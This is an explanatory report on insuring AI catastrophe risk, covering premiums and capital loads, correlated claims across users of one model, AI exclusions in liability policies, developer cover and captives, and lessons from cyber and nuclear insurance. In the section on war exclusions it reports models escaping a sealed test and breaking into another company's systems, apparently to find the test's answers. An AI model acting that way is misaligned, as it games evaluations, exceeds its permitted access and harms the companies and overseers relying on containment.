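Those shareholders could lose everything they put up, so they want a return on it. Suppose they want 8% a year on top of what the money earns in safe bonds. With P as the premium in millions of dollars,

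P = 26 + 0.08 × (1,000 − P)

which gives P = 106 / 1.08, or about $98m. That is nearly four times the expected loss. The extra $72m is the capital load, the part of a premium that pays for the capital an insurer holds against a bad year. Staff, brokers' commissions and tax would push the price higher still.

The load makes cover for rare disasters especially poor value. The table shows the premium for a $1bn policy that pays in all three events and for two narrower policies.

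| Policy pays in | Chance per year | Expected loss ($m) | Premium ($m) | Premium ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events A, B and C | 2.6% | 26 | 98 | 3.8 |
| Events B and C | 0.6% | 6 | 80 | 13 |
| Event C only | 0.1% | 1 | 75 | 75 |

Making the disaster rarer reduces the expected loss but hardly changes the capital required, because the insurer still needs $1bn if the worst happens. These prices apply if the insurer sets the capital aside for this policy alone. A large insurer could charge much less by using the same capital to back hurricane and earthquake policies, since those disasters seldom coincide with an AI accident.

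Even so, the example company's shareholders might not want the policy. A $1bn loss would cost them 0.25% of their $400bn, so they have little reason to pay $98m to avoid an expected loss of $26m. Large companies still buy liability insurance for other reasons. Trout notes that insurers are good at handling claims and preventing losses. Customers may also insist on it.

### One failure at thousands of customers

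An insurer with many unrelated policies needs much less capital for each, because they will not all claim in the same year. Consider an insurer that keeps enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, which is roughly the standard that European regulators set. If it has a single policy with a 2.6% chance of a claim each year, it needs the policy's whole limit, because 2.6% is well above one in 200. If it has 100 unrelated policies of the same kind, it expects 2.6 claims a year and will receive more than seven in fewer than one year out of 200, so it needs only 7% of the total limits.

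| Policies sold | Money needed, as a share of total limits | Premium, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.8% |
| 100, unrelated | 7% | 2.9% |
| 10,000, unrelated | 3% | 2.6% |
| 10,000, all claiming together | 100% | 9.8% |

Expected claims are 2.6% of the limits in every row. With 10,000 unrelated customers, the capital load almost disappears. If all 10,000 rely on one AI model and a defect in it harms them all at once, the insurer loses that saving because its risk is the same as if it had a single very large customer.

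Real customers fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk can make cover expensive or leave claims unpaid. Suppose each customer has a 2% chance of its own failure and a 0.6% chance that the model fails everywhere. The shared failure is more likely than one in 200, so the insurer again has to hold the full limits and charge 9.8%. If the chance of a shared failure were 0.4%, the same standard would let the insurer hold only about 3% of the limits. A shared failure would then bankrupt it and leave most of its customers unpaid, because insurers have limited liability too.

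Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a loss in which one AI provider's mistake "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank study of the American market, quotes him and compares the danger to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. The study's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, promotes one of the policies it recommends, but most of its account of the market comes from insurers and brokers.

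An insurer that covered both a developer and its customers would be more exposed, because one defect could lead to claims under both kinds of policy.

### Why an insurer may refuse a risk

An insurer selling a single $1bn policy can deal with uncertainty about the probability of a claim by charging more. On the same assumptions, it would need a premium of $83m if the yearly chance of a claim were 1%, and about twice that, $167m, if the chance were 10%. If it could not tell which was right, it could charge $167m and make money on average either way.

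Careful developers may not accept that price if the insurer cannot tell them from careless ones. Suppose half of all developers have a 1% chance of a claim and half have a 10% chance, and each developer knows its own risk but the insurer does not. A policy priced for the average risk of 5.5% costs $125m. The careful developers, for whom $83m would be fair, decline it, leaving the insurer with the careless ones. The premium still exceeds their expected claims of $100m, but the insurer earns only about 3% on its capital instead of the 8% its shareholders want. It therefore has to raise the price to $167m, which puts off any careful buyers still interested. This problem, which economists call adverse selection, can shrink a market or close it altogether.

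Insurers know much less about AI than their customers do. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in that market. According to CSIS, the survey found that underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI and rely mostly on opinion. Underwriters also can't always examine the models themselves. Most could not test Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, because the company limited access to it due to its hacking ability. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Buyers might also take less care once they were insured, a possibility discussed in a later section.

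To protect its solvency, an insurer may turn away even a customer whose risk it understands. Suppose an insurer has $20bn of capital, and 1,000 users of the same model each want $25m of cover. At a premium of 9.8% of the limit, it can sell about 887 policies and still pay every claim in full if the model fails for all of them at once. It has to refuse the other customers, however careful they are. A prudent insurer would not stake all its capital on one cause. If it were willing to risk $1bn, it could sell only 44 policies at that limit, or offer all 1,000 users a lower one.

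Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. They include whether losses are random, how large the maximum and average losses are, how often losses occur, and whether the insurer knows as much about the risk as the buyer. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI in October 2025. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three, raised significant problems on five and passed one. The study's detailed discussion lists the failures as maximum loss, average loss and the insurer's lack of information, but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

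Underwriters struggle to estimate the average AI loss, or to predict what the next claim will cost, because losses so far vary so widely. Air Canada had to pay C$812 after its chatbot misinformed a customer. The engineering firm Arup lost $25m to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its executives, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright lawsuit.

AI may still be insurable. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about its insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because ordinary policies were already paying some AI claims and a specialised market would develop. Their argument is strongest for accidents that affect one customer at a time. It does not address the capital an insurer needs for a failure that affects all its customers at once, which would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on the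 probability of such a failure.

### Estimating disasters that have never happened

Insurers usually estimate a risk from past claims. If N disasters have occurred in T years, the estimated frequency is N / T, and multiplying it by the average loss gives the expected loss per year. This method fails when N is zero, because the estimated frequency and its estimated variance (the frequency divided by T) are then both zero. Taken literally, that means a disaster is certain not to happen. But a few years without a disaster are only weak evidence of safety, since a disaster with a 2% chance each year has about a 90% chance of not occurring in five years.

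*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling the gap with written scenarios, an idea borrowed from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury describes hypothetical attacks in detail and asks insurers to estimate their losses from them. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11am on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing from the south-west.

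Their procedure for AI has a similar division of labour:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of a possible disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make, and leaves it in 20 New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people before the system closes.
2. Underwriters who did not write the account estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost.
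3. The agency combines these figures with the record of any disasters that have really happened.
4. It publishes the scenario and the revised estimate, then starts again with a new scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues measure how much risk an analyst would miss by skipping this exercise. If a scenario has yearly probability λ and average cost ξ, and the analyst accounts for only a fraction π of the risk, the error is (π − 1)λξ. With event B's figures of 0.5% and $450bn, and π at one fifth, the analyst would underestimate the expected loss by $1.8bn a year. The exercise helps most in the early rounds, because people who do not take part would gradually think of some of the same dangers themselves.

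That calculation treats the underwriters' estimates as correct on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which spread the estimates out without changing their average, and they discuss the danger of overanxious forecasters. But until a disaster happens, nobody can check whether underwriters consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Disagreement about the chance of a claim may not change the price of a single policy much. If one underwriter put the chance of a full claim on a $1bn policy at 0.05% and another at 1%, their premiums would be about $75m and $83m, because most of each premium covers the cost of holding capital against the policy. Scenarios could be more useful for finding out which policies would face claims at the same time. If a scenario detailed how a model fails and which hospitals and banks are affected, an insurer could add up the cover it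 had sold to all of them.

### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

Most businesses use AI but don't develop it, and insurers wrote many of their policies before generative AI was common. A policy that doesn't mention AI may well cover an accident involving it. Insurers call this silent cover, and dislike it because they collect no premium for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and employs Trout, estimated in a July 2026 report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

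W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote one of the broadest exclusions, which bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* describes this as an absolute exclusion for policies covering directors and officers, professional errors and fiduciary duties. CSIS objects to the word "alleged" because a company could lose its insurance coverage merely because a lawyer suing it mentions AI in the complaint. Courts have not yet settled how broadly such a clause applies.

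The more common wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms. According to PYMNTS, about 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three optional ISO exclusions for AI to commercial general liability cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

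| Form | Losses from generative AI that it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 matter most for a catastrophe, because bodily injury and property damage are the losses that general liability policies have continued to cover. Aon compared how eight common types of business policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk, and the Geneva Association published an adapted version of the comparison in 2025. Of the 112 combinations, 90 were already excluded and nine had only limited cover. Cover was fully available for the other 13, which included injury and physical damage from defective AI.

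By CSIS's count, more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, including AIG, Great American, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

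These numbers measure how many insurers want the option, but not how many businesses have lost cover, because one filing can apply to many policies or to none. AIG told regulators that AI claims would probably increase, but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He defended the forms, saying that an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all.

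Brokers have resisted the broadest AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that a general exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI would become so mixed up with other causes of an accident that nobody could separate them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports both remarks. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad, but Studer's point is practical. If a nurse gives the wrong dose after reading an AI summary of a patient's notes, an insurer and a hospital could argue for years about whether the injury arose from generative AI.

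An AI exclusion in a hospital's policy may affect the model's developer even though it does not change the developer's own cover, because patients who cannot collect from the hospital have more reason to sue the developer.

### What developers can buy

The disputed $300m for OpenAI is still the only limit on an AI developer's insurance to appear in press reports. In a job advertisement for someone to run its insurance programme, Anthropic lists four areas of cover: directors and officers, cyber, technology errors and omissions, and property and casualty. It also asks for "alternative risk-transfer strategies", which usually means arrangements outside the ordinary insurance market.

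Cover of $300m would cost about $29m a year at the example's rate of 9.8% of the limit. OpenAI had raised $60bn from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor, so it could easily have afforded more. That suggests the limit was low because insurers would not sell more, although OpenAI may also have thought the price too high. Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's broker, said at the time that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. A single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for more familiar risks, such as property damage.

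Developers try to use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that paid OpenAI $200,000 in that period and lost $50m because of a faulty model could recover no more than $200,000 from OpenAI, and its own insurer might have excluded the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for intellectual property, and promise to compensate customers who are sued over it. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses some indemnities with no cap. A contract with a customer can't bind third parties, so someone injured by a cyberattack or a pathogen could sue the developer for the full harm.

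OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves. OpenAI discussed setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some cyber and platform risks. EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much of its copyright settlement Anthropic is paying from its own funds. Sellers adds that the cost of insuring the company's directors and officers has been rising.

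A captive can buy cover from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Unless it does, it only moves the developer's money from one account to another. Suppose the example company put $10bn of its $500bn into a captive that could pay only accident claims. In event B, victims would receive the captive's $10bn first and then share the remaining $490bn with the lenders. They would recover about $410.1bn, compared with $409.9bn without the captive. Shareholders would lose $400bn either way.

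Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as Nolan reports. The filing adds that insurers may lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The figures support this warning, although companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus because investors may sue over one left out. Event B's $450bn would consume about two fifths of the $1.1 trillion surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which also has to back their ordinary policies. The industry could pay for Event A's $10bn loss, and Trout puts the most it will cover for one company at about $20bn, but no known policy gives an AI developer anything close to that.

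### War exclusions in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance followed a similar sequence. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow cover and low limits. Over the next two decades, ISO removed more and more digital losses from ordinary liability policies, and specialised policies came to cover them instead. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave underwriters the claims data they had lacked, and annual cyber premiums in the United States grew to several billion dollars.

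The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017 left insurers facing many claims from a single cause. The American and British governments blamed the attack on the Russian military. The attackers aimed their malicious software at Ukraine, but it spread around the world within hours. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4bn under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court sided with Merck, reasoning that the clause referred to traditional warfare and that insurers could have rewritten it if they wanted it to cover cyberattacks. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

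Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which groups of investors called syndicates sell specialist insurance. From July 2019 it told its syndicates to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. In August 2022 it told them that, from the end of March 2023, stand-alone cyber policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impaired a country's security or ability to function. The policies also had to set out how the insurer and the policyholder would decide which state was responsible for an attack.

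Whether the 2022 rule excludes an attack depends on the size of its effect as well as on who carried it out. A policy that followed the rule might still pay if a foreign intelligence service used a stolen AI model to disable one company's computers, but it would not pay if the service used the model to halt a country's banks or power supply. The exclusion lets insurers keep selling cover for smaller attacks without taking on the correlated claims they find hardest to absorb.

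Coverage is less clear when an AI model attacks without instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. No state was involved, so a war exclusion would not apply. But security chiefs who studied the incident warned one another to check how their policies defined a "user", since a policy that covers only employees and contractors might not cover a rogue agent. Verisk had confirmed 11 days earlier that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

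Cyber insurers have already faced correlated losses, from events such as NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, and they kept their market going partly by excluding the largest ones. CSIS argues that AI is harder to insure than cyber risk was, because a cyber breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software, but these events suggest that the difference is smaller than CSIS claims. AI insurers could also exclude the largest losses, and their policies would then be of little use to the victims of event B or C.

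An ordinary liability policy may not cover claims against an AI developer, even if it has no AI exclusion. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed its social networks to be addictive. An AI developer could face the same outcome if it faced similar claims about a chatbot's design.

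### AI policies on sale

Some insurers sell AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. Munich Re agrees a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate for a particular AI tool, and pays if the tool does worse. It can test the tool beforehand and measure its errors afterwards, so it has the loss data that most AI risks lack. One of its policies covers a tool that screens mortgage applications.

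Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, offers each customer up to $25m of cover for hallucinations and other inaccuracies, poor performance and breaches of regulations. AIUC offers up to $50m and requires customers to pass an audit of their AI agents. Its policyholders include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. AXA XL added generative AI to one of its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that build or deploy their own models. The extension excludes businesses that use someone else's model, such as ChatGPT, probably because they know too little about it to answer an underwriter's questions.

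Stand-alone AI policies have limits of $2m to $50m and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS. If a $50m policy cost $500,000, the premium would be 1% of the limit, about a tenth of the example company's rate. Even with no expenses or charge for capital, the insurer would lose money on average if the yearly chance of a full payout were above 1%. Insurers charging such prices must expect mostly small claims from unrelated customers.

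These policies also have gaps for ordinary buyers. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no "admitted" product was available to replace the excluded cover. An admitted product comes from an insurer that a state has licensed to use forms filed with its regulator. Specialist policies can fill some of the gap, but state guarantee funds generally do not pay claims on a non-admitted policy if the insurer fails. Customers who used the same model could all be left with unpaid claims in the same year.

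The limits are tiny for a frontier developer. The full $50m would cover half of one percent of the loss from event A. Insurers may offer higher limits as they gather claims data, as they did for cyber risks, but data on wrong refunds and faulty mortgage decisions will mostly help them price similar errors. They will learn little from it about the chance of event C, and they would still need as much capital to insure against it. Governments have dealt with that problem for nuclear accidents and terrorism by taking on part of the loss, an option that a later section examines.

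## Whether insurance makes the insured company safer

Liability insurance gives a company less reason to prevent accidents because the company will not bear the whole loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. But it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent them, and the insurer can inspect the company, set conditions or charge lower premiums for good safety practices. Insurance makes the company safer only if the insurer's efforts reduce the risk more than moral hazard increases it.

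### How cover changes the incentive to take care

Suppose an accident would do L dollars of harm, the insurer would pay up to K dollars, and the company could afford the rest. As before, x is yearly safety spending and p(x) is the chance of an accident. The company spends until

−p′(x)(L − K + rK) = 1

Here r measures how closely the premium follows the risk. If the premium is the same no matter how careful the company is, r is zero, and the company ignores the part of the loss that the insurer would pay. If the premium falls by a dollar whenever expected claims fall by a dollar, r is one. The K terms then cancel, and the company takes as much care as it would without insurance.

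Some accidents would bankrupt the company even after the insurer had paid. Shareholders then lose their whole stake, V, with or without a policy, so the condition becomes

−p′(x)(V + rK) = 1

Without insurance, the shareholders' condition was −p′(x)V = 1. The policy does not weaken their incentive to reduce risk, because the insurer's money goes to victims and lenders. If the premium responds to risk, the policy strengthens that incentive slightly.

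The table applies this to the example company and its $1bn policy, using the premium formula from the previous section.

| Yearly value of ruling out the event ($m) | To society | To shareholders, uninsured | Insured, fixed premium | Insured, premium follows risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 180 | 199 |
| B | 2,250 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,005 |
| C | 5,000 | 400 | 400 | 401 |

With a fixed premium, moral hazard reduces the shareholders' incentive to prevent event A by a tenth and does not reduce their incentive to prevent events B and C. A premium that rose and fell with the risk would restore almost all of the lost incentive for event A, but would add only about $1m a year to the value of preventing event C.

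Insurance can do much more for a company with few assets. Suppose a firm worth $20m has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $100m accident. Uninsured, its owners would pay up to $0.4m a year to prevent the accident. With a $100m policy at a fixed premium, they would pay nothing for prevention. If the premium always equalled expected claims, they would pay up to $2m a year, which is what prevention is worth to society. But the firm would have little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily, since most of the cover would benefit its victims rather than its owners. Texas, for example, had to require its small oil producers to carry surety bonds.

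### When the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard

Trout compares the care a company takes with and without insurance. If uninsured companies already took the right amount of care, insurance could only do harm. It can help when something else, such as a race between competitors, has led companies to take too little care. Whether it does depends on how hard the insurer works to reduce losses.

Trout's employer, the AI insurer AIUC, would benefit if governments relied more on insurers. Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it.

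Trout argues that even accurate premiums would not stop developers from racing. Each developer would pay for the accidents it is expected to cause, but one that gains more than that by releasing first would still do so. The insurer therefore has to do something its customers would not, such as refuse cover to anyone below a minimum standard or pay for safety research. An insurer that covers several competitors doesn't mind which of them wins, so it has less reason than they do to neglect such work. Trout expects this to limit the worst behaviour but not to achieve the efficient level of care.

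Several conditions make an insurer more likely to put in this effort:

- It has a few large customers, so that inspecting each one is worth the expense.
- It faces large losses from rare accidents and cannot wait for claims to teach it about the risk.
- It specialises in one industry or is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders.
- It has few competitors who could copy its safety work without paying for it.
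- The law makes clear who is liable, so that fighting lawsuits is less rewarding than preventing accidents.

Research on pollution insurance fits the second condition. Trout reports that cover for frequent, small releases sometimes increased pollution or reduced it only slightly, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. The evidence from car insurance is mixed. One study found strong signs of moral hazard after drivers took out insurance. Another found that drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, although they were already safer than average.

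### The case for insurers as regulators, and the case against

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for relying on insurers in a 2012 law review article, which the Cato Institute published in a shorter version. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulating an activity well takes detailed information about what people do and what it costs others. Insurers collect such information in order to set prices.
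2. Insurers have a stronger motive than officials to use it well. Government regulators are not paid for performance, while insurers have to compete, which a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, treats as central to the argument.
3. Insurers can change what customers do through prices, conditions, inspections and advice.
4. Governments could therefore hand some of their regulatory work to insurers.

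The argument is strongest where accidents are common and competition does not stop insurers from working to reduce them. Car insurers see huge numbers of crashes. They jointly funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers' safety measures mostly offset the carelessness that insurance itself causes. They regard a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, as simply less insurance. In their view, it preserves some of the customer's caution but cannot make the customer more careful than it would be without insurance. Trout partly agrees, but thinks even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour.

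Their objection about motives seems more serious. An insurer can make money from a dangerous customer by charging enough, so it does not need the customer to become safer. Its advice may annoy customers, or expose it to a lawsuit if the advice turns out badly. If the insurer pays for research that reduces accidents, a rival that did not pay for it can offer the same customer a lower premium. Competition, which Ben-Shahar and Logue count as a strength, can therefore discourage prevention.

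Liability insurers also pay for lawsuits, not for all the harm a company causes. A company can reduce what it owes by preventing accidents or by leaving less evidence of its mistakes, and the second may be cheaper for the insurer. Trout concedes that this is the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and wants strict liability for some AI catastrophes partly for that reason.

Abraham and Schwarcz agree that mutuals and specialist insurers can be effective, so much of the remaining dispute is about which kind of insurer AI developers would have. The two sides usually cite cyber insurance and nuclear insurance as precedents.

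### Cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward customers who adopted them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but did little to strengthen security.

They explain first that insurers had trouble judging how secure an applicant was. An insurer typically sent a long questionnaire asking whether the applicant encrypted its data, patched its software and had a plan for responding to an attack. A company could truthfully answer yes to every question and still be easy to break into. For example, it might have encrypted its data badly, or forgotten some old accounts when it introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a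 password. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security saved little or nothing.

Insurers find thorough inspections hard to justify on small policies. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. At the top of that range, a $5m policy brings in $25,000 a year, which would cover little of the cost of testing a large company's network.

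Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, showed how little insurers had learned. Schwarcz and Wolff report that claims surged in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not predicted, and that premiums then rose sharply. Trout mostly blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on less secure systems. The pandemic probably added to the surge, but it cannot explain why the surge began in 2019.

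Insurers have since changed their methods. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly with the help of cloud providers. They also broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of an attack) as conditions of cover.

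It is much less clear whether they reduced successful attacks. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, credits cyber insurers with improving security at countless businesses but gives no figures. Trout's best evidence is that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of NotPetya, and that the ratio returned to its earlier level after rising sharply in 2020 and 2021. This is good evidence that insurers can set profitable prices but weak evidence that customers became safer, because higher premiums and new exclusions would also have lowered the ratio. A comparison of attacks on similar companies with and without cover would be more informative, but neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff offer one in this exchange.

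Some insurers may have made cybersecurity worse. After a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by the insurer have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to keep those findings out of court. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but also less likely to fix the weakness. Trout says laws requiring companies to disclose breaches have reduced this problem.

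EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) is a little more hopeful than Schwarcz and Wolff. It says that insurers' security advice improved as claims data accumulated, and that regulators became more active after an attack on a large American oil pipeline. Even by this account, the improvement took years and the government helped.

### Nuclear power

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool through which insurers jointly cover nuclear plants' liability to the public. It dates from the late 1950s, when Congress made operators carry such insurance. Because ANI is the only supplier of some of the required cover, its safety work doesn't benefit a competitor.

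ANI employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants it covers. It uses the inspections to give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. It also shares its reports and recommendations with the operator. Trout cites research by John Gudgel that found the rating correlated with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, and with an industry safety index that is usually confidential. The rating seems to reflect how safe a plant is, but the correlation doesn't show that surcharges made operators more careful.

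A 1981 study suggests that insurers also judged the overall danger fairly well. It inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those rates mean one accident every four years and one every 200, respectively. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums for rare disasters consist mostly of capital load. Unless the 1981 study removed that part, it overstated how often insurers expected an accident.

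ANI was already insuring and inspecting American nuclear plants when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so its work was not enough to prevent it. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without ANI.

The industry created two more bodies after the accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants and grades each operator. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer that covers some of the operators' other risks. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and NEIL uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it once brought about the dismissal of a utility's two top executives by passing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

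Trout says that critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers a good share of the credit. They probably deserve some of it, but federal regulators can also close an unsafe plant, and operators had just seen one company's accident damage the whole industry. Those pressures grew at the same time as the insurers' efforts, so we can't tell from the fall in incidents how much the insurers contributed.

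### How far AI developers meet the conditions

| What helps an insurer improve safety | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|
| A few large customers | Yes |
| Large losses for the insurer | No, known limits are small |
| A risk that changes slowly | No |
| A way to test the risk | Yes, if the developer gives access |
| Clear liability | No, courts have decided few cases |
| A specialist or mutual insurer | Specialists exist, but offer small limits |
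| No easy way to self-insure | No for the largest companies |

Because there are so few developers, an insurer could get to know each customer well. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100m already get far more attention than smaller ones. But an insurer with only six customers would learn very slowly from claims. If each had the example company's 2.6% yearly chance of a claim, the insurer would see one about every six years, usually involving a model quite unlike those on sale when it wrote its first policies.

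An AI developer may release several models during a one-year policy, so an assessment made at renewal can soon be out of date, whereas a nuclear plant changes little between inspections. Trout points out that testing a live AI system for weaknesses is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor, and can go on all year. An insurer could also require particular protections, such as those against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that experts do not agree on how to secure AI models. Without such agreement, an insurer may not know which condition would protect AI models the way multi-factor authentication was meant to protect password logins.

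Trout's fallback argument is that even crude pricing helps. If premiums rise with a developer's size and the number of people using its models, they discourage it from expanding too fast, even if they don't reflect how careful it is. The logic is sound, but a premium of $98m would hardly slow down a company considering a release worth $4bn a year.

Even a specialist insurer with no competitors could have a reason to oppose higher safety standards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with common practice in its industry. If the insurer funded research that raised the common standard, customers that fell short of it would be easier to sue. The insurer would want every developer to meet the current standard, but might not want that standard to rise. Trout thinks strict liability would remove this problem.

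A large developer can avoid an outside insurer's demands by insuring itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. The captive's managers would answer to the company they were supposed to inspect, and Trout expects them to do little or nothing about the race, overconfidence or neglected research.

Insurers who exclude AI give up their influence, which CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion may discourage a business customer from using AI, but it gives the insurer no reason to find out how the developer tests its model.

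In 2024, Trout argued that the usual obstacles to insurers' safety work would be absent for AI catastrophes, but he assumed compulsory insurance and a pool like ANI, which a later section examines. Neither exists for AI today, and by 2025 Trout thought the safety benefits were unlikely to appear without government action. He therefore disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about the present market less than it seems. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start with rules requiring developers to test their systems and report harm. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they note that California's SB 53 takes roughly this approach, requiring reports on risks and safeguards instead of concentrating on liability.

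### What a $1bn policy could change

The example company might struggle to buy its $1bn policy. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover an AI developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout doubts that the market would supply much more than $500m.

If the company did get the policy, the premium would barely change how it handled the worst risks. Even with a $20bn policy, the commercial maximum, ruling out event C would save it only around $19m a year in premiums. On the earlier assumption about how well safety spending works, that saving would raise the amount shareholders want to spend on preventing event C from $147m to $154m, still far below the efficient $512m.

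The conditions an insurer attaches to a policy could influence a company more than the premium does. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a requirement for selling to large businesses. If customers who brought the example company $4bn of yearly profit insisted on proof of insurance, losing its policy would cost it about forty times the premium. An insurer could then demand outside testing before each release, or better protection against theft of the model, and expect the company to agree. The insurer would have less power if a competitor offered the same proof on easier terms, or if customers accepted coverage from the company's own captive insurer.

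The insurer would use that power mainly to protect its own $1bn. To avoid claims, it would pay up to $20m a year to rule out event A, $5m to rule out event B and $1m to rule out event C. Some precautions would reduce all three risks, so the public would get a good deal of protection from them even if the insurer worried mostly about event A. But even event A would use up the whole policy. Once harm passes $1bn, the insurer has no more money to lose, so it has no financial reason to pay for containment measures that would stop a $10bn accident from becoming a $5 trillion one.

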